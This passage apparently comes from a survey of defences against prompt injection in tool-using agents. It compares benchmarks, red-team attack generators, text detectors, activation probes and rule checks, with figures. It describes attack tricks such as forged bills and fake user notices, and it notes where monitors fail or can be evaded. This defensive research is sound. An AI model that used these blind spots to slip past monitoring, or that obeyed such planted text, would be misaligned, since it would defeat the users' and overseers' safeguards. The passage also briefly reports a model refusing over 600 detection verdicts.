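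The benchmark had other faults. Its program planted the attack only if a description of the data source matched one of four fixed phrases, and otherwise continued without warning. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent, yet the benchmark counted each as an attempt. It also attributed task failures caused by missing files to the defence, so even an agent with no defence appeared to block legitimate work. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had a reported attack success rate of 62.8%, but the rate was zero in Shaw's corrected test, even though the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases.

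Shaw does not name the benchmark, so it is hard to tell how many published results share its faults. *AgentDojo* avoids the scoring error because it checks where the money went. Shaw's corrected test is small, with five tools and 43 attacks, none adapted to the defence, and Shaw cautions that a rate of zero on it doesn't mean the model is safe. Checking arguments is clearly the better rule, but it can undercount harms because it recognises only those the test's author specified.

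### Thousands of copies of one attack

A large number of test attacks is reassuring only if the attacks differ from one another. Developers often automate red-teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system, by training a second model to attack the agent. They keep every attack that works and then train the agent to resist those attacks.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such attack generators on 560 practice tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke into 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke into 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. The most successful of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of test cases and the other copy in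 27.5%.

They think this happened because the generators repeat themselves. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns as much reward for reusing that trick as for finding a new one. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the generator could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

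To test this explanation, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the trick behind each attack. They then measured how well the tricks collected so far accounted for a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both generators, the score stopped rising early in training, with thousands of attacks still to come. Their own generator, which earns an extra reward for a new trick, scored much higher. The evidence is suggestive, but the score depends on a language model's judgement, and their own generator was trained to improve that score.

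The evidence that the larger collection did harm is weaker. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the test had only 40 cases, so the difference was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons, but those gaps of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The collections came from different generators, so they differed in more than size.

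Both collections of attacks seem to have helped the agent compared with no training, though the larger one helped less. Zorz notes that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues trained agents rather than detectors, but repeated attacks would distort a detector's test results in the same way. If 95% of the attacks in a test set use one trick, a detector that recognises only that trick has a true-positive rate of 95%. That rate would match the one for the detector in the first table, even though this detector would miss every other kind of attack. A developer who reports a true-positive rate should therefore also report how many different tricks the attacks used and how many attacks of each kind the detector caught.

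## How well do detectors that screen tool outputs work?

Some detectors that read tool outputs as text catch most standard attacks and almost never flag a harmless output, but only in certain tests. Liu compared fifteen such detectors on three sets of attacks, and none did well on all three. A detector's results seem to depend largely on how closely the test text resembles its training text.

### Small classifiers

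Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a small language model that classifies text. It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). According to Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the model takes a plain string and labels it "benign" or "malicious". The label is based on a score between 0 and 1, so developers can set their own threshold.

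A classifier like this learns which patterns of words go with harmless and malicious texts by training on a large collection of labelled examples. It doesn't see the user's request, which limits what it can look for. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the first Prompt Guard tried to detect a broad range of attempts to divert a model from its goal. It raised too many false alarms, because nobody can tell whether "please pay this by Friday" is an attack without knowing what the user wants.

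Version 2 of Prompt Guard has a narrower target. *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, Meta's technical summary of the model, classes text as malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. An email that politely asks the assistant to send the plumber's money to a different account would fall outside that definition.

On Meta's private test, version 2 caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 21.2% for version 1. AUROC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. Meta credits a new training objective that trains the detector to give its highest scores to text resembling known attacks, even when the other text is unfamiliar.

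Chennabasappa and colleagues also applied the 86M version to saved *AgentDojo* runs by ten models. It cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. But all the runs used the same attack template, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

Prompt Guard 2 can read only 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Meta advises developers to cut longer text into pieces and scan them in parallel. The text as a whole then gets the highest score of any piece:

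    score(o_t) = max( score(piece 1), ..., score(piece m) )

Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra observation does in a long task. A cut can also split a planted instruction into two halves that both look harmless. Overlapping the pieces, as the 2026 detector Sheltron does, reduces this second problem. PIGuard, another small classifier, read only the first 512 tokens of each output in Liu's tests, so it could not have detected anything after that.

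PIGuard's developers were trying to solve a different problem, which they call over-defence. Attacks often contain words such as "ignore", so a classifier may learn to flag the word itself, even in a harmless question about ignoring a warning in some code. In *InjecGuard* (2024), Li and Liu (a different Liu) tested four open detectors on 339 harmless texts full of such words, and none classified more than 60% of the texts correctly.

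The detector now called PIGuard was first trained on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. It was then run on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a sign of bias. A language model wrote 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens, and these were added to the training data. The final version had an average accuracy of over 83% across harmless texts, attacks and harmless texts with trigger words.

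### Judge models that see the user's request

A judge model can compare a tool output with what the user asked for. Liu made two simple judges from general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to say whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Before answering, a model assigns a probability to each possible first word, which gives a score that a developer can compare with a threshold:

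    score = P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) )

The judges' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Liu's prompt told the judges to answer "No" if the text only described a procedure or contained ordinary requests between people. Without that exception, a judge might flag every bill as a request for payment, but the exception may also lead it to pass an email in which a stranger posing as the plumber asks for payment to a new account.

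Sheltron, a small classifier, has an input for the user's goal, but it performed worse when given the user's request there. At a 1% false-positive rate, adding the request more than halved the share of *AgentDojo* attacks that Sheltron caught. At the default threshold, it raised the share of harmless *τ-bench* outputs that Sheltron flagged from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's developers don't document this use of the input, so they may never have trained the detector for it.

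### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu started with the most downloaded prompt-injection detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and added several that developers built for agents in 2026. Liu left out two other detectors because they flagged every sample of ordinary software documentation.

The harmless *AgentDojo* outputs were the 339 from the replay of correct tool calls described earlier. To get injected outputs, Liu planted an attack everywhere the benchmark allows one, ran the same calls again and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the attack text, but *AgentDojo* rearranges line breaks when it writes out a record, so the search missed every copy of one common attack and labelled those outputs harmless.

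The table shows the share of attacks that seven of the detectors and both judges caught at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Detector | *AgentDojo* | *τ-bench* | *BIPIA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
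| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A developer who chose a detector by its results on *BIPIA* would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every *AgentDojo* attack. This mistake is realistic, since Mozilla.ai concluded from *BIPIA*'s emails and tables, in a 2025 comparison cited by Liu, that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

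Liu compared the benchmarks' rankings of fifteen detectors using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.01 between *BIPIA* and *AgentDojo*. Even between the two agent benchmarks it was only 0.28, which could easily be chance with so few detectors.

False alarms were more predictable. The detectors' rankings by how often they flagged harmless outputs at their default thresholds had a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2, which would have interrupted 69.1% of *AgentDojo* tasks, flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs there and 66.9% on *τ-bench*. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a test on ordinary prose would have made it look safe to use.

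In one *AgentDojo* task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated." PIGuard gives this record the highest possible score, 1.00. If the harness drops flagged outputs, the agent never learns that the change worked, so the false alarm makes the task fail even though nobody has attacked the agent.

At its default setting, PIGuard catches 73.1% of *AgentDojo* attacks but also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test. Raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 1% makes it miss nearly all the attacks, because some harmless outputs score as high as the attacks do.

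The judges did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, though Horizon-Labs beat them on each with a far smaller model. The judges missed most of the attacks in *BIPIA*, partly because many of them don't ask for an action. The Qwen judge caught 61% to 69% of *BIPIA*'s attacks on code but only 1% of those that alter the answer to the user's question, for example by reversing the answer's text. Liu's prompt was about actions and tasks, and Liu didn't test other wordings.

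Every detector except PIGuard also missed most *BIPIA* attacks that ask for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93%, and the next best, the first Prompt Guard, caught 39%. For the bill-paying assistant, missing these attacks matters less than missing an instruction to move money.

### Why the rankings change

Liu's explanation is that detectors work when an input's form resembles their training data, whether or not they have seen the particular attack. A classifier trained on short prompts may miss an instruction in a calendar record, even if that instruction was in its training set.

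PIGuard provides the best evidence, because its training data is public. That data includes 1,116 inputs from *BIPIA*, with the surrounding emails, tables and code. *BIPIA* divides its attacks into a training half and a test half, and Liu's main results use only the test half, none of which appears in PIGuard's data. But both halves come from the same source, and *BIPIA* inserts them into the same kinds of document. PIGuard's 95.1% is therefore a score on attacks and documents similar to those it was trained on.

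PIGuard's training data also included 53 of *InjecAgent*'s 62 attacks, but as short prompts, not inside tool outputs. When Liu planted all 62 in *τ-bench* product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording did not help PIGuard detect it in new surrounding text.

By contrast, Horizon-Labs' developers trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. Liu searched five of its training sources and found no attack text from any of the three benchmarks. The detector still led on both agent benchmarks and flagged none of the harmless *AgentDojo* outputs at its default threshold.

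This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Prompt Guard 2's developers don't report training it on agent data, yet it caught more than half the attacks on both agent benchmarks and flagged almost no harmless content. Sheltron, which was trained on agent data, caught only a fifth of the *AgentDojo* attacks. The type of attack must matter too. *AgentDojo*'s attacks are often blunt commands to the model, which Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect. Liu gives much the same explanation for Prismor, which was trained on prompts and did well on *AgentDojo* but badly on *τ-bench*.

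The detectors also differ in size, design and how much text they read. Truncation isn't a good explanation for why PIGuard caught only 2.1%, since Prismor had the same 512-token limit and caught 72.2%. But only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs publish enough about their training data for Liu to check it, and that check could find only exact copies. A stronger test would train the same model twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs.

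All the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds on the rates against attackers who try to evade detection. Liu also set the thresholds on the test's own harmless outputs, which makes the detectors look better than they are.

The *AgentDojo* test also has fewer distinct harmless outputs than the 585 Liu counted. That total covers three rounds, one for each attack template, and the counts imply that the same 195 outputs stayed unchanged in each. A false-positive rate of at most 1% therefore allows only one false alarm among the 195, so two harmless outputs that happen to look suspicious can sharply lower a detector's score. This probably explains why the Llama judge's 55.3% has a 95% confidence interval running from 26.6% to 75.2%. PIGuard flagged 39 of the 195 at its default threshold, too many to put down to chance.

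The large differences in the table are still convincing, but the order of the top few detectors is not. A developer choosing among them should measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, which requires no attacks and no language model. Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and Prompt Guard 2 are reasonable candidates, because they caught more than half the attacks in both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms.

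### Web pages

Web pages are longer and messier than *AgentDojo*'s records, and they contain many harmless things that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and buttons with instructions. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 14,719 realistic pages, built using the structure of pages that a real browser agent had read. Both the harmless and the malicious pages contain harmless look-alikes, so a detector can't succeed by flagging everything hidden.

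The look-alikes made the models less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages passed, for more than 20 models. It averaged 90.2% on pages with no look-alikes and 81.2% on pages with three. The models also did better on explicit commands (84.9%) than on attacks disguised as ordinary page text (74.6%), and they found attacks in hidden parts of the page more easily than attacks in visible paragraphs.

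The paper's own detector, also called BrowseSafe, is a version of Qwen3-30B fine-tuned on 11,039 of these pages. It splits a long page into non-overlapping pieces, scores them in parallel and flags the page if any piece looks malicious. It runs while the agent's model is planning its next step, so the user waits less. The agent may therefore read an attack before the detector flags it, so the harness has to hold the next tool call until the detector finishes.

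When BrowseSafe flags a page, the harness replaces the tool's output with a short notice that it has blocked the content. Without the notice, the agent might assume the tool had failed and try again. The notice leaves out the details of the attack because repeating them could still influence the agent.

The table compares detectors on the 3,680 test pages. The paper doesn't list the share of harmless pages flagged, but its balanced accuracy figures imply approximate values:

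| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | about 2% | under 1 second |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 79.2% | about 6% | about 2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with reasoning) | about 80% | about 6% | 23 to 36 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22.1% | under 1% | 0.19 seconds |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to give a verdict on more than 600 of the pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as an alarm. The two general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But half a minute per verdict is too slow for an agent that reads dozens of pages.

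BrowseSafe's lead has the same weakness as PIGuard's on *BIPIA*, because its training and test pages came from the same process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. They also retrained their detector with certain kinds of page left out, then tested it on those pages. The detector's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of attacks caught, was 0.905 in the standard test, 0.935 on unfamiliar websites, 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page.

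This is better evidence for Liu's explanation than a comparison of fifteen unrelated detectors, because only the training data changed, not the model. New surroundings reduced the detector's performance more than new attacks did. But the results only partly support the explanation, because unfamiliar websites didn't reduce performance at all.

### Removing text instead of flagging it

If one calendar event contains an attack, dropping the whole tool output also loses every genuine appointment. A filter can instead remove the suspicious part and pass on the rest. MINE, which Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) designed for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, keeps only the text most relevant to the user's request. It does not try to recognise attacks, and relies on planted instructions usually being off-topic.

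The method needs no training of its own:

1. Split the text at the ends of sentences, joining neighbouring sentences until each piece has at least 50 characters.
2. Use an existing embedding model to turn the request and each piece into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. Give every piece the same weight, then adjust the weights in 20 small steps to increase the objective below.
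4. Keep the pieces with the highest weights (five from a short text, or 40 from a long one) and put the most relevant first.

The objective is

    −½ · log(1 − s²)  −  α · V

Here s is the similarity between the request and the weighted average of the pieces. V is the spread of the pieces around that average, and α, which the researchers set to 0.4, sets the weight of V. The first term estimates the mutual information between the request and the selected text, which is how much you can learn about one from the other. It grows as the selected text gets closer in meaning to the request. The second term penalises pieces that don't fit with the rest. An advertisement for shoes in an article about architecture would score poorly on both terms.

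In question-answering tests with Llama-3.1-70B, planted instructions succeeded 70.5% of the time without a defence, and the model answered only 39.4% of questions correctly. With the MINE filter, attacks succeeded 0.55% of the time and accuracy rose to 91.9%. The filter barely changed accuracy on clean text, which was 92.5% without it and 92.2% with it. Keeping the five pieces most similar to the question, without MINE's penalty for spread, let 7.6% of attacks through, so the penalty appears to help. MINE did much worse on long documents when the attacker knew how it worked, and 23.2% of those attacks succeeded.

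The evidence for agents is weaker. Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 510 *InjecAgent* cases. It cut the attack success rate from 96.5% to 2.1% with Llama-3.1-70B and from 98.8% to 0.1% with a Qwen3 model. But RAGDefender, a simpler filter that had failed badly in the question-answering tests, did slightly better on the same cases. The planted instruction is easy to isolate in a short tool record because it is often the only odd item.

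The *InjecAgent* test also measured only whether the agent's next step was in the right format, not whether the agent could still do the user's job. With Llama, the share of correctly formatted steps fell from 98.8% to 90.2%. The agent version of MINE keeps at most the top 80% of pieces by weight, so it discards part of most outputs even when there is no attack. If it discards a bill's due date or account number, the agent can't pay the bill correctly. The risk is greater with structured records, because they often have no sentence endings to split on. Phan and colleagues had to add a rule that splits these records at the commas between fields, and they list structured data among the method's limitations.

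A relevance filter also doesn't stop a forged bill. When the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, the false account number is among the most relevant text in the inbox, so MINE would probably keep it. The researchers similarly note that passages planted to change an answer are on the same topic as the question by design, unlike instructions planted to change the task.

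## Can an agent's internal activations reveal an attack?

The detectors in the last section classify a tool output by its words, whereas a probe uses the numbers that the agent's own model computes while reading it. In standard tests, probes distinguish tool outputs with planted instructions from clean ones almost perfectly, but much of that accuracy comes from cues unrelated to the attack. Probes are much worse at detecting whether the agent has chosen the wrong tool or argument.

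### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation or hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns one of these lists into a score between 0 and 1:

    score = σ(w · h + b),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, at one chosen layer, of the last token before the agent begins its reply. By that point the model has processed the whole history, including the newest tool output. The probe multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ then converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, not the agent's model.

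The model has to compute h anyway to reply, so a probe adds only a few thousand multiplications, whereas a judge model has to read the tool output again. The probe's score is also ready before the agent has written its next tool call.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained such probes on *AgentDojo* runs by eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. They labelled a moment 1 if the latest tool output contained a planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeyed it, and 0 otherwise. On applications, attacks and system prompts kept out of the training data, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979. They chose which layer of each model to probe using results from this same test, which slightly inflates the figures.

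An agent may obey a planted instruction even when its activations clearly indicate an attack. The researchers had a language model rewrite attacks until they fooled the agent, and the probes still scored 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. As a defence, the harness then started the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injected instructions whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. In a set of especially difficult cases, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 43.2% to 3.0% for Qwen3.5-9B. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 65.6% to 69.1% for Qwen3-8B but fell from 93.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3.5-9B.

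### TaskTracker

An activation reflects everything in the history, including the user's own request. TaskTracker, which Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Get my drift?*, tries to isolate the effect of the outside text by running the model twice, once on the request alone and once on the request together with the text. It then classifies the difference:

    Δ     = h(request + outside text) − h(request)
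    score = σ(w · Δ + b)

Both times, the harness wraps the input in a prompt asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out. The model never writes the list, because the probe needs only the activation at the end of the prompt. The list should stay the same if the outside text only supplies information, but a planted instruction would add to it.

On six open models, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 at the best layers. The attacks in its training data were harmless extra requests, such as trivia questions, but it also detected malicious requests of kinds absent from that data. It could also distinguish a question put to the model from the same question asked rhetorically in an article. In Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC for this task was 0.997 at a late layer but only 0.577 at an early one. This distinction is useful for an agent that reads bills and emails, which contain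 many questions and requests meant for people.

TaskTracker's AUROC was 0.934 on a harder private collection that included long documents, code and synthetic emails, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. But most of the tests used a question and a passage of text, not an agent making a series of tool calls. TaskTracker checks for an added task, so there is little reason to expect it to detect a forged bill, which leaves the task unchanged. Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is unclear what the activations capture and why the method works.

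### Passing the test without the model

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that a classifier can pass the usual test without seeing any activations. Its positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and its negative examples are other moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups differ in more than the injection, because *AgentDojo* places its attacks at predictable points in a task and an attack usually makes the tool output longer.

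Researchers collected about 23,000 *AgentDojo* runs from each of six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, including the step the agent had reached and the length of the latest tool output, and none of the text. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of activation probes. A classifier using only the four numbers that describe the position in the conversation reached 0.80 to 0.86.

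Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) had given a similar warning in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*. For one web agent that works with images, information about the run was enough by itself to get a perfect score. Dong and colleagues replied that this study had only 80 runs. In their own data, the gap between training and test results shrank as they added examples. They took this as a sign that the probe was relying less on shortcuts, but a small gap doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in both sets. If attacks arrive at similar moments in the training and test runs, a probe that has learned their timing will do well on both.

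### One bill, five versions

To find out what a probe responds to, Kale and Vishwanath kept the point in the agent's task fixed and changed only the text. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, and the agent opens the bill's file. In the attacked version, the file contains a formatted block presented as an important message from the user, with instructions to make a transfer to another account first and to include the name of the user's music streaming service.

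The "clean twin" is the same moment in a run without an attack. The agent opens the same file at the same step, but finds only a car rental charge of 98.70 and a request to pay by bank transfer. Since this text contains no attack, a probe that flags the twin must be responding to the point in the run.

The harmless look-alike keeps the formatted block, with its greeting and signature, but the message inside says only that a planning review has moved to Friday. A probe that flags it is probably responding to the formatting. The other two versions are the attacker's request without any formatting and a harmless instruction to a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

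To fix this, they added clean twins, look-alikes and the other moments from clean runs to the training data as harmless examples, and unformatted attacks as positive examples. The table shows what the same classifier flagged at a threshold of 0.5, with and without these additions. The figures are medians over the six models. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data, though mostly with different user tasks, and "new" ones did not.

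| What the agent has just read | Familiar, usual data | Familiar, with additions | New, usual data | New, with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that fooled the agent | 100% | 99% | 99% | 88% |
| An unformatted attack | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |
| A clean twin | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| A harmless look-alike | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| A harmless instruction to a person | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |

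In familiar applications, the additions cut the false alarm rate on clean twins from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%, and on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. Probes trained with Dong and colleagues' recipe had more false alarms than the same classifier trained on the usual data, with medians of 80% on clean twins and 98% on look-alikes. Dong and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for their reminder, so the reminder probably appeared at many harmless moments too.

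The probe needed both kinds of example. Adding only clean twins left it flagging 89% of look-alikes, and adding only look-alikes left it flagging 37% of clean twins. Clean twins from the same moments as the attacks also helped much more than an equal number of clean moments from elsewhere. The look-alikes only partly fixed the formatting problem. In familiar applications, the improved probe still flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two other attack formats.

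The results in familiar applications may also be too favourable. *AgentDojo* reuses one attacker's account in each application, so a probe could learn to recognise the account number instead of the attack.

### Stricter thresholds and new applications

A developer could also reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath tried a threshold that flagged only 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. In familiar applications, the probe trained with the added examples then caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for a probe built with the earlier method. Most of this gain came from the new classifier, which caught 91% when trained on the usual data alone. The added examples had a larger effect on false alarms on look-alikes, reducing them from 44% to 2% with the same classifier.

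Attacks were harder to detect in new applications. With the threshold from the training applications, the improved probe caught 82% of successful attacks and the probe from the earlier recipe caught 80%. When the researchers set the threshold using each new application's normal traffic, the improved probe caught 74% and the earlier one 87%. They explain that this stricter threshold is higher than most clean twins' scores, so the position shortcut does little harm.

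The results also varied between models. With the threshold set so that 5% of clean twins raised an alarm, the improved probe caught 96% of attacks on Qwen3-8B in new applications but only 31% on Qwen3.5-9B. A developer should therefore test a probe on the model and application it will monitor. The improved probe looks like the better choice for an agent that reads a lot of harmless instructions. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that if half of a new application's normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the improved probe would send about 45,000 outputs per million to a slower second check, compared with about 81,000 for the earlier recipe.

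They also trained a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words in the latest tool output. With the added examples and the threshold from the training applications, it caught every successful attack in familiar applications for the typical model. In new applications, it caught only 38% with that threshold, while the probe caught 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. So the best argument for a probe here is that it takes little compute and its threshold carries over better to new applications. The results don't show that activations contain information about these attacks that is missing from the text.

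Kale and Vishwanath tested their probe on only one benchmark, *AgentDojo*, with a single system prompt. They didn't compare it with trained text detectors such as Prompt Guard 2, or test attackers who try to evade it. They cite earlier work showing that an attacker can optimise an input so that the activations look harmless. Dong and colleagues tested rewritten attacks, but these were optimised to fool the agent, not to disguise its activations. Abdelnabi and colleagues did try to disguise the activations, but they used only two simple prompts, including one that told the model to lie about its new instructions, and both failed. None of this shows how well a probe would work against an attacker who can test many versions of an attack on it.

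### Can activations show that a tool call is wrong?

All the probes above look for a planted instruction in what the agent has read. A probe could also examine the agent's decision, which might catch the agent's own mistakes as well as attacks. For this, researchers label each tool call as right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, tested this at Amazon on agents that calculate things such as loan repayments. Their classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, reads the last layer's activations at the tool's name, its arguments and the end of the call. It can therefore flag a call after the agent writes it but before the harness runs it.

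The classifier judged about 73% to 86% of calls correctly, depending on the model. With the Qwen model, 83% of the calls in the detailed results were correct, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have beaten the classifier's 74%. Asking the agent the same question several times and comparing the answers was about 94% accurate, but took several times as much computation.

Healy and colleagues' classifier caught 53% of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong calls, compared with 79% for repeated sampling. They claim that the classifier catches more wrong calls than repeated sampling, but they compare averages that include correct calls.

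Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, collected 750 tool calls from each of 18 open models and trained linear probes on the activation at the end of each call to detect incorrect calls. They analysed only the models that got more than 80% of the calls right. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and those on the middle and late layers worked best. Many probes still scored above 0.75 when tested on types of error they had not been trained on. This suggests that the activations contain a fairly general sign of error, which also appears when an argument has the right format but the wrong value.

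The probes' signal is too weak to justify blocking calls on its own. To catch 90% of wrong calls, the probes had to flag about 34% of correct ones with 70-billion-parameter models, and 50% to 60% with models of about 8 billion parameters. If one call in ten is wrong, probes on even the larger models would raise more than three false alarms for each wrong call caught.

Neither of those studies involved an attacker. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes only on harmless *AgentDojo* runs, then tested them on other tasks, with and without attacks. The probes read the last layer's activation just before the agent wrote its tool call. For comparison, Bhandari and Lingthep measured the model's uncertainty as it wrote the call, using the entropy of its token probabilities. Entropy is higher when the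 probability is spread more evenly over the possible next tokens.

The table gives the AUROC of the probe first and of the uncertainty score second:

| Condition | GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.699 / 0.718 | 0.621 / 0.799 | 0.695 / 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.676 / 0.723 | 0.642 / 0.819 | 0.702 / 0.763 |
| System override | 0.621 / 0.711 | 0.575 / 0.782 | 0.431 / 0.758 |
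| Tool poisoning | 0.711 / 0.733 | 0.642 / 0.799 | 0.731 / 0.759 |

The uncertainty score did better than the probe in all twelve comparisons, but only the large difference for Qwen2.5-14B under system override remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In that case, the probe's AUROC was 0.431, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones.

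The probe was already weak on harmless runs, though, and prompt injection and tool poisoning changed its results only slightly. The study's design may explain some of this weakness, because it had only 1,027 harmless training records across the three models and used the last layer, which Yeats and colleagues found may not be the best one. A probe designed differently might do better, but these results give a developer no reason to choose a probe over a simple uncertainty score.

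The comparison also excludes 311 steps where the agent failed to make a required call, because those steps had no call tokens to score. Omitting a call was the most common kind of failure in the office tasks that Naik and colleagues tested.

None of the three studies tested a tool call that accurately uses false information. If the bill-paying assistant correctly copies the account number from a forged bill, it has made no reading or copying mistake, so there is no obvious reason why a probe for errors or an uncertainty score would flag the payment.

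### Who can use a probe

Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. A developer who uses a model through an API normally gets back text, and perhaps some token probabilities, so they cannot attach a probe. The provider can, and Anthropic does in many of its products. Teams that host an open model can also use probes, but they must train a separate one for each model.

Dong and colleagues suggest that developers who can't access their agent's activations run a small open model as a stand-in and read its activations instead. They tested this by having Qwen3-8B process the records of other models' runs. A probe on Qwen3-8B's activations detected planted instructions about as well as each model's own probe did.

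Running a small model over the agent's history makes it possible to use probes with rented models, but it takes extra compute. A probe on the small model's activations can detect a planted instruction in the history, but not whether the agent itself is about to obey it.

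## How can a proposed tool call be checked before it runs?

A decision detector examines a proposed tool call before the harness runs it. It can apply fixed rules, use a trained model to rate the call, test whether the agent would make the same call without the user's request, or estimate how the rest of the agent's run will go. If the detector raises an alarm, the harness's response determines whether the user's task ends there or continues safely.

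### Rules on tools and arguments

The simplest decision detector is a few lines of ordinary code. For the bill-paying assistant, one test could combine the list of confirmed accounts with the limit of 500 from the earlier examples:

    allow pay(account, amount) only if
        account is in confirmed_accounts
        and amount + paid_today(account) ≤ 500

The rule uses only the call and the harness's own records, so planted text can't change its result, and it adds almost no delay. But somebody has to write the rule in advance, which is easy for a payment tool with two arguments and much harder for a command line, which can run any program on the computer.

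Debenedetti and colleagues tried having a language model read each user request and pick the tools that the task needs, while the harness blocks all the others. In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that the model sometimes leaves out a tool that the agent needs, and that an attacker can choose a goal that requires only the permitted tools. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a plumber, the payment tool must be permitted, and an attacker needs only that tool to steal money.

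Many mistakes don't break any rule that a developer could have written beforehand. Naik and colleagues, who sorted agents' failures on 580 office tasks into five types, built three more flexible checks:

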